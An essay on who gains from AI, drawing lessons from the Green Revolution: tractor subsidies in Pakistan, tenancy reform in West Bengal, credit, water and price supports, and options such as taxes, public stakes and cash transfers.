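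Advice that requires more judgement may also help less. The small-business owners in Kenya who received an AI adviser did no better on average, and those who had been struggling did worse. The World Bank's claim that AI could let developing countries do in a decade what might otherwise take a century is therefore a hope. The bank itself reports that it is hard to find definitive evidence of AI speeding up growth or improving public services on a large scale.

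### "A Green Revolution for AI"

The economist Daron Acemoglu proposed a public response to these problems in a 2020 article for Project Syndicate, where he called AI a classic example of inappropriate technology. A few companies in rich countries and China directed most of the research, and they concentrated on automating work. Automation might suit a country where workers are expensive, but India and Brazil have plenty of workers and less capital, so they need technology that makes workers more useful.

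Acemoglu wanted researchers in rich countries to develop AI that helps workers instead of replacing them. He doubted this would be enough while technology companies funded and directed the research. He therefore called for "a Green Revolution for AI", in which developing countries would decide what they needed and start building it, with money and coordination from organisations such as the United Nations.

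He somewhat overstates how far developing countries led the original Green Revolution. He writes that most of the intellectual leadership came from them, and credits IR8 partly to the Indian scientist Gurdev Khush. But Khush joined IRRI in 1967, after IR8 had come out, and American foundations helped found and fund the institute. Asian scientists and governments did a great deal to adapt and spread the new varieties, so the history is better evidence for a partnership than for development led mainly by poorer countries.

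Acemoglu also wrote before chatbots became popular. The same model can now automate a job in Chicago and tutor a child in Ghana, so it is harder to say that AI as a whole is inappropriate. It matters more whether anyone adapts AI for uses that bring in little money.

### Cheap to adapt, expensive to lead

Adapting AI is much easier than adapting a crop. Plant breeders have to wait for each generation to grow, and the international centre for sorghum needed 11 years to release its first high-yielding variety. A developer can download an open-weight model and retrain it on local text within days or weeks. Developers have built on such models to make SEA-LION for Southeast Asian languages and Latam-GPT for Latin America.

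Building the strongest AI models costs far more than plant breeding ever did. The World Bank expects five American technology companies to spend more than $750 billion on AI infrastructure in 2026, which exceeds Argentina's yearly output. A public AI programme in a poor country would therefore have to start with a model that someone else had trained, whereas IRRI could aim to breed the best rice in Asia.

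It would therefore depend on companies continuing to publish good models. If they stopped, the models people had already downloaded would gradually fall behind newer ones. The share of notable new models that are open has been falling since 2020, according to the World Bank.

Local versions can also go out of date. If a government spends two years building a model for its national language and a company then releases a general model that works better in that language, as GPT-5 did with Korean, much of the government's work would be wasted. Recordings of local speech, soil measurements and tests of whether medical advice suits local patients should stay useful longer, because developers can use them to improve or check the next model.

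The case for public money is strongest where companies have little reason to adapt AI themselves. They can expect to earn much less from improving a model's Chichewa than from improving its Japanese. Published Chichewa data would be a public good, like the new rice varieties, so governments or foundations would probably have to pay for it.

Few of the poorest countries are ready to lead such a programme. More than 80 countries had published national AI strategies by mid-2026, but only one of the 25 low-income countries, Rwanda, had. A strategy may not achieve much by itself, but a government without one probably isn't organising research with its neighbours.

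### AI for farmers

Some of the institutions that bred the Green Revolution's seeds have come closest to Acemoglu's proposal. CGIAR, the network that includes IRRI, CIMMYT and CIAT, has set up an AI Hub. Another effort is AgriLLM, an open language model for farming developed in the United Arab Emirates. Public research centres have run crop trials for decades, and the results could help a model give advice suited to a particular place.

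Farmers can already use some simpler tools. Nuru, a phone app that works offline, diagnosed diseased leaves better than farm advisers did. It could be very useful where advisers rarely visit. But a correct diagnosis increases the harvest only if the farmer can get a treatment or a healthy plant to replace the sick one.

In the Indian state of Telangana, farmers with small plots received weather forecasts from an AI system and adjusted their plans to the risks they faced. Some spent up to a third more on their farms, while others made net savings of up to $560. These are the largest effects, so the average farmer will have gained less. The extra spending pays off only if the forecast is right and the harvest is good.

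Forecasts could reach some of the people the Green Revolution missed. Farmers who depend on rain can lose a season's seed by planting too early, so they have more need to know when the rains will come than farmers who can pump water from a well. Sending the forecast to one more phone also costs almost nothing, whereas extending a canal to one more village is expensive.

Farmers still need money to act on what they learn. If a forecast promises good rains, a family that can borrow may plant more and buy extra fertilizer, while a poorer neighbour with the same forecast cannot. And if millions of farmers respond to a good forecast by planting more of the same crop, its price will fall. A trial in a few villages would not show this, because the villages' extra harvest is too small to affect the price.

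## Policies that changed who gained, and their counterparts for AI

Governments changed who gained from the Green Revolution, sometimes unintentionally, by setting machine prices, tenants' rights, the supply of credit and water, and grain prices. Many farmers gained little from the new seed because they could not borrow, and a farmer who cannot borrow likewise gains little from a good forecast.

### Cheap tractors in Pakistan

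Between 1966 and 1970, the World Bank's lending arm for poor countries financed loans for Pakistani farmers to buy tractors. The government also made tractors cheaper by exempting imported farm equipment from taxes and tariffs and letting importers buy dollars at an artificially low rate (Kaneda 1977, *Interactions between Agrarian Structure and Agricultural Innovations in Pakistan*). A tractor and its implements cost a farmer 32,340 rupees but would have cost 52,079 at world prices, according to Ahmed (1975), in *The Economics of Tractor Mechanization in the Pakistan Punjab*.

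Ahmed modelled farms in Pakistan's Punjab province to estimate how much work there would be if a tractor replaced the bullocks.

| Model farm | Hours of work per acre with bullocks | Hours of work per acre with a tractor |
|---|---|---|
| 50 acres, canal water only | 344 | 256 |
| 25 acres, canal and tubewell | 429 | 519 |
| 50 acres, canal and tubewell | 399 | 402 |
| 75 acres, canal and tubewell | 399 | 312 |

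On a 50-acre farm with a well, a tractor let the farmer sow a second crop in time, and that crop needed about as much work as the tractor saved. Without a well there was no water for a second crop, so the tractor only replaced people. The tractor also reduced work on the 75-acre farm. Kaneda's census figures for 1972 show that large Punjab farms, of 20 to 60 hectares, had about ten times as many tractors per hectare as farms of up to 3 hectares.

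Tenants could lose even where the total amount of work grew. A sharecropper keeps part of the harvest, so when HYVs made the harvest bigger, the landlord had to share the increase. With a tractor and a few hired workers, the landlord could farm the land himself and keep the whole increase. Ahmed expected many tenants to become landless labourers.

*The consequences of farm tractors in Pakistan* (McInerney and Donaldson, 1975) evaluated the loans for the World Bank. *Farm mechanization in Pakistan* (Lockwood, 1981) summarises the Bank's conclusion: farmers who bought tractors earned good returns, but tenants lost land to them and landless families lost work. A survey in Punjab in 1978–79 generally supported this conclusion. By then the government had increased tractor imports from about 4,000 a year to 15,000.

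Tractors explain much less of the change in farm sizes across Pakistan as a whole. Between the censuses of 1960 and 1972, the number of farms of up to 3 hectares fell by 45 percent and the average farm grew from 4.0 to 5.3 hectares. Kaneda estimates that 1.1 million small farms disappeared. But Pakistan imported only about 25,000 tractors between 1966 and 1972, at a rate of 4,000 a year, so each would have had to replace more than 40 farms to account for this loss.

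It is also unclear how many farmers bought tractors because of the subsidy. Hayami and Ruttan attribute much of the growth in tractor use in South and Southeast Asia to cheap credit and overvalued currencies. Ahmed found that a tractor on a 50-acre farm with a well earned a return of 46 percent a year, and still earned 32 percent when he valued machines, fuel and crops at world prices. The 32 percent reflects higher crop prices as well as a more expensive tractor. On his figures, correcting the tractor's price alone would have left a return of perhaps 20 to 25 percent, still more than the 15 percent he thought borrowing should have cost.

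A thresher, which was cheaper than a tractor, might have raised farmers' incomes nearly as much. In the model, a farm with bullocks, a well and a 5,000-rupee thresher earned 28,446 rupees a year after running costs, compared with 30,928 for a farm with a tractor and a well. The farm with the thresher also provided more work. But few farmers had bought threshers, and Ahmed could not explain why, so the model's estimate of their value may be too high.

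The nearest counterpart for AI is a tax system that favors software and equipment over workers. American employers pay a payroll tax of 7.65 percent on most wages but not on software subscriptions. An employee who earns $100,000 costs at least $107,650, so a firm would save money by replacing that person with an AI system that costs $105,000. A 2025 law also lets companies deduct the full cost of most new equipment in the year they buy it. Companies can deduct wages immediately too, but the worker still pays tax on those wages, while the equipment deduction leaves little or no tax on the ordinary return from a machine.

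These rules matter most when AI and a worker cost about the same. If AI does a job for a tenth of the wage, removing a 7.65 percent tax will not save the job. Pakistan could also have stopped subsidising tractors while still supplying seed, whereas a tax on AI would fall both on firms that use it to replace workers and on firms that use it to help them.

### Secure tenancy in West Bengal

Landlords in the Indian state of West Bengal could evict sharecroppers fairly easily until 1977, although a 1955 law was supposed to protect them. A landlord only had to say that he wanted to farm the land himself, and officials usually took his side. A newly elected left-wing government then closed most of the law's loopholes and sent officials from village to village to register tenants, in a campaign called Operation Barga.

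A registered tenant could stay for good and pass the tenancy on to his children, and in most cases the landlord could take no more than 25 percent of the harvest. *Empowerment and Efficiency* (Banerjee, Gertler and Ghatak, 2002) reports that more than 65 percent of the state's estimated 2.3 million sharecroppers had registered by 1993.

A bigger share gives the tenant a reason to grow more. Suppose fertilizer costs the tenant 60 rupees and adds 100 rupees' worth of grain. A tenant who keeps half the harvest loses 10 rupees, but one who keeps three-quarters gains 15. The landlord might have offered a bigger share without a law if that had made him richer too, but in Banerjee and colleagues' model it doesn't when tenants are very poor. They couldn't pay a high fixed rent after a bad harvest, so the landlord does best by taking half the output, even though the tenant then makes only half the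 effort that would be best for the two of them together.

Security of tenure has a less certain effect. A tenant who expects to stay will invest more in the land, but the landlord can no longer use the threat of eviction to make him work harder.

Banerjee and colleagues compared West Bengal with neighbouring Bangladesh, which had no such reform, and compared districts where more tenants had registered with those where fewer had. They found that the reform increased harvests, and their estimates imply that it explains about 28 percent of the later growth in farm productivity. In *Land Reform and Farm Productivity in West Bengal*, Bardhan and Mookherjee (2007) used records from individual farms and accounted for other state programmes of the time, such as supplying seed and building roads. They also found a positive effect, but mostly on farms without tenants. Better incentives for sharecroppers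 therefore cannot be the main reason that harvests grew, and sharecroppers were not the only ones who gained.

The reform did little to change who owned land. Bardhan, Luca and colleagues (2010) collected land histories from about 2,400 households for *Evolution of Land Distribution in West Bengal 1967-2004*. Among families who had lived in the village since 1967, land per household fell by about 40 percent, and the share with no land rose from 39 to 46 percent. The division of households accounted for 86 percent of the fall in land per household, and land reform for 2 percent. Inequality within villages rose by about 10 percent on the Gini measure, again mainly because households divided.

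A separate programme that gave land titles to the poor reduced inequality and landlessness, while tenant registration had no significant effect on either. These findings come from a preliminary draft that relies on people's memories of almost 40 years, and only about two-thirds of households gave fully consistent answers. The comparison is also slightly unfair to registration, which gave tenants more of the harvest and was never meant to give them the land.

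The protection also caused long-term inefficiency. Registered tenants could not legally sublet, so a tenant who found better work elsewhere could not rent the field to a neighbour who would farm it well. *Does Sharecropping Affect Productivity and Long-Term Investment?*, which draws on a listing of 96,000 West Bengal households, estimates that these arrangements were wasting at least 25 percent of potential efficiency.

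Workers bargaining over AI are in a similar position to tenants bargaining over a harvest. Hollywood's screenwriters went on strike in 2023 and won a contract that bars studios from requiring them to use AI. If workers can refuse a change, their employer has to offer them part of the gain.

But a landlord in West Bengal still needed somebody to farm the field, whereas an employer whose AI can do the whole job needs no worker. Strong rights for existing staff might even encourage employers to automate. Hayami and Ruttan suspect that rules on rents and tenancies had a similar effect on farms, by discouraging large owners from renting out plots and encouraging them to buy tractors. Operation Barga also protected people who already had a tenancy. Similar rights for employees would not protect people who have not been hired, and in the United States, firms with jobs exposed to AI have mostly hired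 fewer young people instead of dismissing older ones.

Another proposal is to pay people for the data that AI companies train on. If Anthropic had paid out 5 percent of its revenue from the first half of 2026 to a billion people who have written something online, each would have received about 80 cents. If it had divided the same money among 50,000 professional authors, each would have received about $16,000. Data payments could therefore matter a lot to a small profession but would hardly change how the gains from AI are spread across a whole population.

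### Credit, water and computing power

Much of the government help for buying what the new seeds needed went to the farmers who needed it least. Cline argued that unless a government is committed to equality, rich farmers' share of its help will be at least as large as their share of production. In Pakistan, large farms produced more per acre than small ones, the reverse of the usual pattern in India. Khan (1979), in *Farm Size and Land Productivity Relationships in Pakistan*, traces this to public policies that gave large farms better access to purchased inputs.

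The same national policies had different results in Pakistan's two main farming provinces, as Kaneda's figures for 1972 show.

| | Punjab, farms up to 3 hectares | Punjab, farms of 20–60 hectares | Sindh, farms up to 3 hectares | Sindh, farms of 20–60 hectares |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Private tubewells per 100 hectares | 1.03 | 1.09 | 0.04 | 0.49 |
| Cropped area with fertilizer (%) | 43 | 43 | 39 | 60 |

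In Punjab, small farms had about as many wells per acre as large ones and fertilized as large a share of their land. In Sindh, small farms were far behind on both. Kaneda points to tenancy as the most striking difference between the provinces. Landlords owned all the land on 63 percent of Sindh's farms, compared with 28 percent of Punjab's. A tenant whom the landlord can evict has little reason to drill a well and no land to offer as security for a loan. The provinces also differed in other ways, including how much of their groundwater was too salty to use, so tenancy may not explain the whole gap.

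Pakistan later tried to direct credit to people whom earlier lending had missed. *Small Farmers Credit Project*, by the International Fund for Agricultural Development (IFAD), a UN agency, describes an IFAD scheme that lent to small farmers, tenants and labourers through the country's agricultural bank. Credit officers travelled to remote areas so that borrowers did not have to visit a branch. IFAD reports that borrowers improved their irrigation and harvests, but it ran the project and does not compare them with similar farmers who did not borrow.

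For AI, the equivalent help would be computing power, open-weight models and training. India's government, for example, rents AI chips to researchers and start-ups at a subsidised price. There is very little evidence yet on whether such programmes change who gains. In the Kenya trial, even a free AI adviser did not help struggling business owners. In Denmark, nearly all workers used chatbots where employers encouraged them and provided training, but their pay did not rise.

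When computing is in short supply, a subsidy for every buyer mostly raises the price, a problem that well-designed irrigation schemes avoid. With the elasticities from the memory-chip example (0.2 for supply and 0.6 for demand), sellers would collect 75 percent of the subsidy. A subsidy that only small firms can claim raises the price much less, so those firms keep most of the benefit. Computers also go out of date within a few years, while a canal can water the same fields for decades.

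People with the experience to check AI's work may be harder to provide than chips. Since firms have little reason to train beginners, there is a good case for using public money to share the cost of their first jobs. Evidence on AI does not yet show whether this would work. If AI learns to check its own output, some of the training will have been wasted.

### Price supports and free electricity

India's government has bought wheat and rice at guaranteed prices since the 1960s, which protected farmers from the fall in prices that bigger harvests would have caused. The benefit depends on how much a farmer sells. If the guarantee raises the price by 1,000 rupees a tonne, a farmer who sells 50 tonnes gains 50,000 rupees and one who sells one tonne gains 1,000. A labourer who buys half a tonne in the market may pay 500 rupees more. In 2015 an official committee estimated that only about 6 percent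 of India's farmers sold grain to the government at these prices.

Punjab's state government added free electricity for farmers' pumps in 1997. An extra hour of pumping costs a farmer nothing, so he has no reason to stop until more water would no longer help the crop. The guaranteed price also encouraged farmers in this fairly dry state to grow rice, which needs a lot of water. Punjab's farmers now take out roughly one and a half times as much groundwater each year as flows back in. As the water table falls, farmers need deeper wells, which small farmers are less likely to be able to afford.

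Limits on pumping might have cost farmers little if governments had set them early. In Ahmed's model of the Pakistani side of the border in 1970, cutting the well water a farm could use from 400 to 200 acre-inches a year reduced its net revenue by only 8 percent. The farmer replaced some wheat with oilseeds, which need less water. Halving the water again cost much more. Ahmed used world prices, which made oilseeds attractive, but a guaranteed price for wheat and rice gives farmers a reason not to switch.

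Once farmers had these benefits, governments found it very hard to take them away. The farmers' parties that emerged as HYVs spread had made such benefits a central demand. Punjab brought back electricity charges in 2002 but dropped them a few years later. In 2020, India's government passed three laws to loosen state control of farm markets. Farmers, many of them from Punjab and Haryana, feared that it would end guaranteed prices next, and they camped outside Delhi for about a year until the government repealed the laws.

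Giving farmers cash would have been less wasteful, and *Inefficient Redistribution* (Acemoglu and Robinson, 2001) offers a theory of why governments often don't. Farmers who receive a single cash payment can leave farming, and a later government may ignore the smaller, weaker group that remains. A higher grain price benefits only those who keep farming, so it keeps the group large enough to defend the policy.

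Land prices make subsidies even harder to remove. If a subsidy is worth 1,000 rupees a year on a hectare and the interest rate is 10 percent, buyers will pay about 10,000 rupees more for that hectare. A buyer who has paid this extra amount gains nothing from the subsidy but would lose about 10,000 rupees if it ended. Bell (1990), in *Reforming Property Rights in Land and Tenancy*, thinks that ending selective subsidies and tax exemptions for the rich is a more promising aim in normal times than taking land from large owners. Most successful land reforms followed a war, a revolution or independence.

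Organised groups could capture compensation for losses from AI in much the same way. Dockworkers on the US East and Gulf coasts, who can stop a large share of the country's trade, won a contract in 2025 that limits automation in their ports. Young people who would have become programmers have no union and may never know which job they lost. Established professions would probably be the first to make claims on a fund for "workers affected by AI".

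Technology companies are an organised group too. Many US states exempt data-centre equipment from sales tax, which saves the most money for the companies that buy the most equipment, just as free electricity helps farmers with the biggest pumps most. The comparison with groundwater is looser, because paying a translator for lost work does not use up anything that other translators need. Badly designed compensation for work lost to AI would waste money, but it would not do lasting damage as groundwater depletion does.

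### Taxing the gains afterwards

A government could instead let AI spread and then tax the people who gain most. A tax on land is the classic example, because landowners cannot respond by supplying less land. Memory chips are like land only until factory owners have time to build new factories. With the elasticities used above, the owners would pay 75 percent of a tax on memory at first, but only 30 percent once the new factories had raised the elasticity of supply to 1.4. Buyers would pay the rest. A tax that people expect to last could also discourage the new factories that would end the shortage.

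In October 2025, Anthropic published a list of policy ideas that included a tax on the tokens AI models produce. The tax would be simple to collect from large companies, but a fixed amount per token would raise the price of cheap AI by the largest percentage. A tax of $1 per million tokens would add 4 percent to a price of $25 per million and 200 percent to a price of 50 cents. Firms could also avoid the tax by running an open-weight model on their own computers.

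The same list included national funds that would own stakes in AI companies. A fund gains little on average if it buys shares at the market price, since that price already includes the profits investors expect. It would still act as insurance, because it would grow most if AI companies took a much larger share of national income than investors now expect. Governments can get better terms when a company wants something from them. In August 2025 the US government took about 10 percent of the chipmaker Intel, mostly in return for grants it had already awarded. But a government that owns part of a company may be reluctant to regulate it or help its competitors.

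Governments could pay out the money as cash to everyone, which avoids having to decide who lost a job because of AI. For example, NVIDIA's operating profit is running at about $310 billion a year. If the US government took half and divided it among some 270 million adults, each would get about $570 a year. That would help a poor family but not replace a salary. Most other countries could not tax those profits at all.

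A common objection to giving people cash is that they will work less. In a three-year American trial led by Eva Vivalt, 1,000 people on low incomes received $1,000 a month. They worked less than a comparison group, but only by about 1.3 hours a week. Others object that redistribution reduces saving, and therefore investment. Cline tested this with data on rural Brazil by calculating the effect of a 20 percent rise in total income. Families would have saved 27.7 percent of their income if the richest fifth received the whole increase, and 23.0 percent if the other four-fifths did.

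### Which policies to choose, and when

The table ranks the policies by how well the farm evidence supports them as ways to help people with less.

| Policy | Evidence from farming | Main doubt about AI | When it must be in place |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stronger rights for tenants or workers | Several careful studies found bigger harvests, and the law gave tenants a larger share | Does nothing for people whom firms never hire | Before employers can do without the workers |
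| No subsidy for replacing workers | Surveys found that tenants lost land to farmers with tractors, and a model suggests that tractors reduced work on some farms | Makes little difference if AI is far cheaper than people | Before firms reorganise around AI |
| Help for small users to get complements | Small farms kept up where they had water, but there are few controlled comparisons | Nobody is sure which complements will stay scarce | When the technology arrives |
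| Taxes, public stakes and cash | Almost none from these cases, though trials of cash exist | Profits may be in another country | Stakes before share prices rise, cash at any time |
| Price supports or payments to particular groups | Good evidence that the largest sellers gained most | Organised professions may take most of the money | Only with an end date set at the start |

Ranking these policies only by how well they suit AI would change their order. Tenancy reform has the best evidence, but it relies on employers continuing to need the people it protects, and that is what is most in doubt. Cash payments have the least support from the Green Revolution, but they are the only policy here that would still work if AI could do most jobs. Governments can also start them late, provided they have already found something to tax. They have less time to change how they tax software and to pay for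 first jobs, because firms are already deciding how many beginners to hire.
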